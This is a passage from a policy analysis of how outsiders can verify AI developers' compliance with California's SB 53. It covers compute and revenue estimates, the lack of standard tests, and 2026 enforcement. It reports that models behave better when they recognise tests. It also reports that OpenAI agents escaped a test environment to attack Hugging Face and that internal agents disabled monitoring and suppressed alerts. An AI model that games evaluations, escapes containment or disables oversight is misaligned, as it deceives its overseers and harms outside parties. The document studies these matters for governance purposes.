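Outsiders can be fairly sure that the state laws cover the best-known AI developers, because those companies are far above both thresholds. Outsiders can't reliably tell whether a smaller or newer company exceeds a threshold. Test results are even harder to check, because there is no official test to repeat, and a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use without anyone at the developer knowing.

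### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute needs only two numbers. One is the model's parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens it trains on, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, explains in its guide *Estimation* why training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

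Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^26. The developer then adds 40% more through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.008 × 10^26. Both state laws count the later training, so the model is now a frontier model. An outsider who knew the model's size and original training data, but not the amount of later training, would wrongly conclude that the laws didn't apply.

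Using the wrong parameter count in the formula can also produce a misleading estimate. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and the formula should include only the parameters in that part. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its original training would have taken a tenth as many operations.

Many leading developers publish neither number. If Epoch AI knows which chips a developer used and for how long, it can estimate training compute from the hardware, but it usually has to assume that the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their top speed. When it doesn't know the hardware either, it can estimate compute from how well the model performs. It plots the benchmark scores of models whose training compute is known against their compute and fits a curve. It then reads off the compute that would normally produce the model's score,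 repeats this for other benchmarks and takes the median.

Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known figures for some models and estimating them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. With an error of 2.2 times, a model estimated at 10^26 operations could easily have used anything from 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which get better answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, so their scores are a weaker guide to how much computation went into training.

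Its database sorts estimates into three grades, with 90% ranges that extend a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. For the whole range to lie above the legal threshold of 10^26, a confident estimate has to exceed 3 × 10^26 and a speculative one 3.1 × 10^27. A regulator who relied only on outside estimates could therefore make a strong case against a company far above the threshold, but almost none against one just over it.

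### Which models are above the line?

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for some large models from 2025. All the estimates except Grok 4's come from a list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025.

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | How firm is the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5 × 10^26 | Largest known training run |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
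| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | Preliminary; still in training |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| o3 | OpenAI | No figure | Speculative; above 10^25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No figure | Speculative; above 10^25 |

Only the two Grok models are clearly over the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it.

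An outside estimate near the threshold of 10^26 operations is weak evidence of which side a model falls on. For GPT-4.5, the figure in the table is well below the threshold. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's main training run, and puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations, which would put GPT-4.5 above the threshold. This comparison is rough, since the two companies used different hardware at different times.

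GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many tasks. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for everything afterwards. New methods for the later stage let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the first-stage compute. So a better model is no longer good evidence of a bigger training run. Outsiders also have the least information about the later stage, because the formula needs a token count that developers rarely give.

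Few public figures exist for the training compute of 2026 models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, or 25 times the threshold. One informal guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is about half that. The leading 2026 models are therefore almost certainly covered, but outsiders infer this from the trend and the developers' hardware, not from anything the developers have disclosed about the models.

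Hardware is easier to see. Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images and building permits. The biggest it knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip runs at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the site could pass the threshold in about two days. Even a rough estimate is enough to conclude that its owner can train frontier models.

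Since September 2026, Epoch AI has also published estimates of how much computing five leading developers use in total (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The estimates cover rented and owned chips, and they combine research, training and serving customers (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Like a cloud provider's bill, such a figure can show that a company could have trained a frontier model, but not that it did. The five companies are also the ones whose status is least in doubt. A start-up that rents 30,000 chips for three months in other companies' data centres builds no new one that would appear in satellite images.

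### What can outsiders learn about revenue?

Outsiders can easily check the revenue of developers inside large listed companies, because the laws count the revenue of affiliates and the parent company publishes its accounts. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes indirect earnings, such as advertising income that depends on AI models, among the ways AI companies make money. Nobody outside Google can say how much of its advertising income depends on its models, but outsiders don't need to know, because the published accounts include all of that income.

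In the United States, an independent private company generally doesn't have to publish accounts, so outsiders rely on what it tells the press, what investors leak, and how analysts interpret both. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's spending on research computing, about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, come from projections that the news site The Information obtained. Part of the 2024 figure was one year's share of the cost of chips, which was spread over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess how many. OpenAI is one of the most closely reported private companies in the world, so figures for a less famous developer will be less reliable.

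High spending doesn't prove high revenue. A start-up can raise billions from investors, spend the money on chips and sell almost nothing. It could use well over 10^26 operations to train a model and still be exempt from the duties that apply only to large developers.

Even accurate leaks may not show whether a company near the $500 million threshold has passed it. Suppose a company's annualised revenue was $260 million in January and $760 million in December, and the press reported both numbers correctly. It took in about $510 million over the year if sales rose by the same amount every month, but only about $470 million if they rose by the same percentage.

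An earlier version of California's bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Raising it spared smaller companies, but a fast-growing developer near the higher threshold can still be so new that few outsiders follow its finances. The state can check the developer's revenue by asking for audited accounts or tax records, if it has the power to demand them.

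### No standard test to repeat

Every carmaker in the United States tests its cars on the same official speed schedules, and a second laboratory can repeat the tests. AI developers design their own tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a group that campaigns on AI risk, compares their methods. One developer tested whether its model could find the kind of laboratory mistakes that experienced scientists learn to spot, and had an outside organisation, SecureBio, test the model's knowledge of viruses. Another used multiple-choice questions, among other methods, and compared the results with its own "alert threshold". Both approaches are reasonable, but a pass on one is weak evidence of how the model would do on the other.

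Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a developer's framework treats 50% on some test as dangerous. A model might score 45% when it answers each question once, and 60% when it can use software tools and try several times. If the framework doesn't specify the method, the developer can truthfully report either figure.

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do. It also warned that exams written for humans may be a poor guide to how models perform in real use. The state therefore has no official figure to compare with the one a developer reports.

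Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, but they can't always tell which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate that Anthropic model in 2026. Anthropic's protective policies let a weaker model answer under the same name, and even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to the weaker model was 100%. Such a safeguard may benefit the public by keeping a powerful model away from risky requests, but it also prevents outsiders from testing how dangerous the model is without the safeguard.

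The federal government has better access. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with some developers voluntarily, as the think tank Third Way notes. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI announced the government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model so that safety evaluations could come first. That is closer to how the EPA treats a new car than anything in the state laws. But a developer can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and California can't count on seeing the results.

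### When the model behaves differently in a test

A test result can also be wrong when the developer has run the test properly and reported it honestly, because models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. Ferrara argues that some models meet the definition of a defeat device even though nobody installed one.

Ferrara's definition is based only on behaviour and has three parts. Something about the input must distinguish tests from ordinary use. The model must respond differently depending on that feature, and its developer must not have declared this. The difference must make the test result look better than the model's ordinary performance on whatever the test measures. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in tests and 80% in ordinary use, and the other conditions hold, the gap is 18 percentage points. The definition excludes declared filters that refuse certain requests,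 and models that simply do worse on unfamiliar material.

Intent doesn't matter under this definition. According to Ferrara, such behaviour could arise by accident because training rewards a model for what its graders see. Behaving well only when graders are likely to be looking earns as much reward as behaving well all the time, so training may strengthen that habit. Ferrara compares this to camouflage, which can evolve in an animal that doesn't know it is hiding.

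Ferrara's paper collects 30 published cases and classes 19 as having emerged from training and 11 as the work of people. Those numbers don't show how common the problem is, because Ferrara chose the cases to cover different types, with at most two of each. The paper reports no new experiments, and critics of the main studies it relies on point out that the models' behaviour changes a great deal with the wording of the researchers' instructions, so the researchers may have partly caused it. A later study saw similar behaviour in other models without the original instructions, which weakens that objection but doesn't remove it. Ferrara calls accidental defeat devices a working assumption, which seems about right, because there is good evidence that models can behave this way but very little about how often commercial models do.

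Some of the 30 cases stretch the definition of a defeat device. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one it released, to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. LMArena said it had expected Meta to interpret its policy differently, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking and changed its rules. Ferrara counts this as a defeat device, but it is more like giving the inspector a specially prepared car. The remedy is also simpler, since a tester only has to insist on the version customers will get.

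Checking is harder when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 2% of ordinary cases, recognises nine tests out of ten, and never behaves unsafely in the tests it recognises. The developer will see unsafe behaviour in about 0.2% of its tests and will honestly report a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in that figure but would not correct it. A second laboratory that repeated the tests would get the same wrong answer, as the EPA did when it retested Volkswagen's cars on the official schedules.

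Volkswagen's engineers knew they had built software to cheat emissions tests, and one employee eventually told the regulators. But if an AI model has a behaviour that nobody deliberately gave it, no employee can report it and no internal document describes it.

The most promising check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. Ferrara proposes keeping the task the same, varying one feature of the test at a time, and looking for sudden changes in the results. Outsiders could do this with a released model. However, nobody has yet shown that the method works, and it would miss any cue the testers hadn't thought of. For models used only internally, the developer alone has the records of ordinary use.

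Unlike American emissions law, the AI laws have a good-faith exception, so an honest developer misled by its model's behavior would probably have broken no rule. That protection may shrink as the problem becomes better known. A developer that reports a reassuring result in 2027 without having checked whether its model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use will find it harder to argue that its claim was reasonable. Ferrara would extend operators' liability to devices that nobody installed, but leaves the legal details to later work.

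### Is AI easier or harder to watch than older industries?

The small number of AI developers makes them easier for outsiders to check. SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies, as Brookings notes, far fewer than the factories that report to the EPA. Journalists, rival companies and research groups follow nearly everything those companies do. If a well-known developer failed to publish a framework, somebody would notice within days.

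This advantage will probably shrink. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The compute threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations cost $500 million in 2025, a run of exactly 10^26 would have cost about $100 million. Chip performance per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, and three more years at that rate would cut the cost to about $30 million, which many more companies could afford. The revenue threshold would keep most of them out of the full set of duties, but it would also leave the state with more borderline cases to check.

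Those projections include only publicly known models, so they leave out any model that a developer uses internally and never announces. They also don't count later versions of the same model separately.

Software is easier to check than a factory in one respect. A stored model doesn't change, so it can be tested again years later, whereas nobody can resample last year's wastewater. A regulator could in principle apply a better test invented in 2028 to a model from 2026 and see whether the developer's claims were true. But SB 53 requires developers to keep only their unredacted documents, not the models.

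However, detecting a false statement late is less useful in AI than in the car industry. Volkswagen's fraud lasted about six years, and regulators could still have the cars repaired or bought back. An AI developer may replace a model within months. If a false statement took two years to come out, the largest training runs would by then be about 25 times as large, at the recent rate of growth. The company might still pay a fine, and the prospect of one might still deter it, but few people would still be using the model.

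Some harm can't be undone. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thieves have copied or that it has let anyone download. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned of "potentially irreversible harms", while acknowledging that experts disagree about how likely they are. After such harm, a penalty can only deter the next company. The evidence from older industries is mostly about catching violators afterwards, so it is least useful for the risks that matter most under the AI laws.

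### The case for "trust but verify"

The California report responds to this uncertainty by proposing to rely on developers' expertise and check what they say. It starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an international scientific review. Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for strong evidence may act too late. Making developers disclose what they know lets a government act early without fixing detailed rules that may soon be out of date, and the disclosures provide evidence for better rules later.

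The argument for verifying developers' statements comes from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research into their products, and oil companies documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting them in public. In both industries, the companies' own experts understood the danger early, but the public didn't get an accurate account of it. That is a reason both to find out what companies know and to have someone else check what they say. The report says that AI companies don't necessarily share those industries' motives, and notes that many have called for transparency themselves. It also cites building codes, seat belts and pesticide rules as cases where government made a product safer without stopping the industry from developing.

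This is a good case for requiring disclosure, and a better one than the car industry alone would provide, because it doesn't depend on a settled official test. An official can check a developer's compute, its revenue, and whether it ran the tests it promised, but has no settled standard for judging whether those tests would have found the danger. Developers and outside researchers are still working on that scientific question. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who defend the same approach in 2026, accept that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

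The 2025 report recommended several ways to help outsiders check developers' statements, including "safe harbors", or legal protection for those who test models. Without this protection, a researcher who probes a model for dangerous behaviour may be sued or lose their account for breaking the developer's terms of use. SB 53 contains no such protection.

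## What has the first year of California's law shown?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By early December, California did not appear to have announced any penalty under it. During the year, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The state sued OpenAI in November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

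Self-certification can fail because a company lies, because its promise is too ambiguous to enforce, or because the law doesn't cover what happened. California's lawsuit alleges false statements, which the state has not yet proved. The watchdog's accusations mostly concern ambiguous promises, and the break-in fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one company, so it can't show how often AI developers misreport.

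### Who published a framework?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that a model will sabotage people's work or escape their control. Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition grew. But the law's rule on publishing and justifying changes applies only to the compliance framework, not to the voluntary policy Anthropic keeps alongside it.

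In May 2026, more than four months after California's law took effect, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for the law and also uses to meet a European code of practice. Until then, the dispute over OpenAI's compliance with the law had focused on its Preparedness Framework, an older policy for rating dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. OpenAI kept that policy as a statement of its own approach, so it now has two documents that define catastrophic risk differently.

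Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had each published a voluntary framework, or a draft of one, by February 2025. Those documents predate SB 53, so they don't show which of the companies consider themselves covered by it. All five easily pass the revenue test if they count their affiliates. It is unclear whether Microsoft and Amazon trained any of their own models with enough computing power to be covered, and a company that believes it is exempt doesn't have to tell California.

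### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

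OpenAI replied that a model needs the safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

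Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity in them. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had ranked first on benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have resolved any doubt before the release.

The critics are right about the timing. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A note in one model's safety report leaves the framework's original wording in place, and outsiders have no warning that the company reads that wording narrowly.

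If OpenAI's reading of the ambiguous wording was reasonable, the good-faith exception would probably protect its claim to have complied. But that exception covers statements, not conduct, so OpenAI could still owe a penalty for leaving out the safeguards if a court decided that the framework required them. A judge might hesitate to fine a company over an unclear sentence, but if judges always gave developers the benefit of the doubt, developers would have a reason to write unclear frameworks.

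The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action on the allegation since. It may have investigated and found no violation, but because it hasn't said so, other developers still don't know how California would interpret a disputed promise.

### The missing risk tiers

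The Midas Project's second accusation concerned OpenAI's new framework, which describes four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. All except manipulation have three tiers, from least to most dangerous. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company published no tiers for the three major releases that followed: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

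OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. It did rate the models under that older framework. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI (2026) called the model its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

The missing tier matters little for cyberattacks. The new framework's top tier describes a model that can attack well-defended targets without human help, which is close to the meaning of "Critical", so readers can guess Astra's tier. Omitting loss of control is more serious because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no matching assessment. The missing manipulation rating probably doesn't matter in California, because SB 53 doesn't list manipulation among its catastrophic risks.

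It is less clear that OpenAI broke a promise. It says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of its loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". In the same chapter, it says it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, but the chapter contains no promise to publish them.

The statute itself gives the Midas Project a stronger argument. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish with each new model a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. OpenAI should therefore have summarised the result of any loss-of-control assessment it did on Astra. If it did no such assessment, it would have to explain why one wasn't appropriate for a model it released weeks after other models had escaped from a test. OpenAI could answer that the summary doesn't have to use tiers, and that the alignment tests in Astra's safety report,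 which check whether the model misbehaves, serve the same purpose.

The Midas Project made both accusations by comparing public documents. This method would not detect a developer that described a safeguard correctly but failed to use it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, software agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. California alleges in its lawsuit that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

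OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, although SB 53 didn't require it to. The company could hardly have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that developers will voluntarily disclose accidents that nobody else has noticed.

California said the attack didn't meet the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026). The law's definitions largely explain why. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and neither company reported any injuries. The damage was also far below what the law defines as a catastrophe.

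The remaining category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack on an outside company by hundreds of agents arguably demonstrated that risk. The agents also got around OpenAI's controls, in a test the company had set up to measure hacking rather than deception. But breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception, so it is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law intends.

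A later incident looks closer to that category. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The public can't check whether OpenAI reported this to California, because the state's public-records law doesn't apply to incident reports (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*).

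In its findings for SB 53, the legislature described incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI (California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025)), which suggests that it had released products in mind. The risk assessments in OpenAI's framework similarly apply to models that the company has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", so it could argue that the framework didn't cover an experimental model in a test environment either. New York copied California's definition of an incident, so an identical break-in in 2027 would probably not be reportable there either.

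### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin reported that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

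The request could benefit OpenAI as well as the public. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one expert suggested that new rules could protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken substantial engineering work and delayed its research. How much an amendment would hurt smaller rivals depends on whether it covers developers below the $500 million revenue threshold.

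OpenAI's wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not an attack on a developer's own systems. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Such an incident could be a useful early warning because it can happen before anyone outside the company is harmed.

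California could cover both kinds of attack by requiring developers to report losing control of a model even when no one is injured. The Office of Emergency Services would then receive many more reports, some of them trivial. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that how to sort incident information is one of the choices California must make early on.

### The investigations and the lawsuit

The first group of state attorneys general to respond, Iowa's and 14 others but not California's, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told it to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and asked it to stop similar hacking tests until it could show that it could run them safely. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, which apply to companies of every kind.

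California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

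The year's clearest allegation of a false statement came on 16 November, when Bonta sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company actually used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Those steps may affect what a court should order now, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were untrue. To prove that charge, the state will have to show what OpenAI promised and how its tests worked.

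According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. A developer's public reports can therefore leave out much of what it knows. The difference doesn't by itself show misreporting, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish such incidents, and some may have been minor. The state learned the larger number by investigating after a public scandal, not from the law's routine filings. It also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

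### Why an older law may be more useful

The lawsuit seeks up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 400 times as high, but the total depends on what a court counts. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the maximum would be:

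80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted every misleading message that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

The older law has other advantages for the state. It generally doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone, and it has no exception like the one in SB 53 for reasonable statements made in good faith. California is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53 provides only for fines. A company that broke SB 53 might also break the older law, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices.

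But a case under the older law may not settle what SB 53 means. If the court decides only whether OpenAI misled the public about its testing, developers still won't know whether a safety report can narrow a framework or whether a missing risk tier is a violation.

### What falls due in 2027

The lack of an announced penalty under SB 53 is weak evidence that developers complied. Investigations and lawsuits take time, and the Federal Trade Commission brought its first case under the Safe Harbor privacy scheme nine years after the scheme began. ARI predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and the public cases of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Those cases began after a watchdog read published documents and a victim detected an attack.

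Official evidence is also scarce, because the law's main public reports start in 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will combine cases and leave out names. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due the same day.

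A count of zero incidents in the first report would be weak evidence of how safely developers had run their tests. A developer could lose control of its agents dozens of times and correctly report none of it, as long as nobody was hurt and no model deceived it in the way the law describes. The office at least has some specialist knowledge to draw on, because Michael Chen, who co-wrote Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' report on putting the law into practice, now works there.

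New York's disclosure statements may show more clearly which companies accept that these laws apply to them. The state uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California, so a company on New York's public list will find it hard to argue that SB 53 doesn't cover it.
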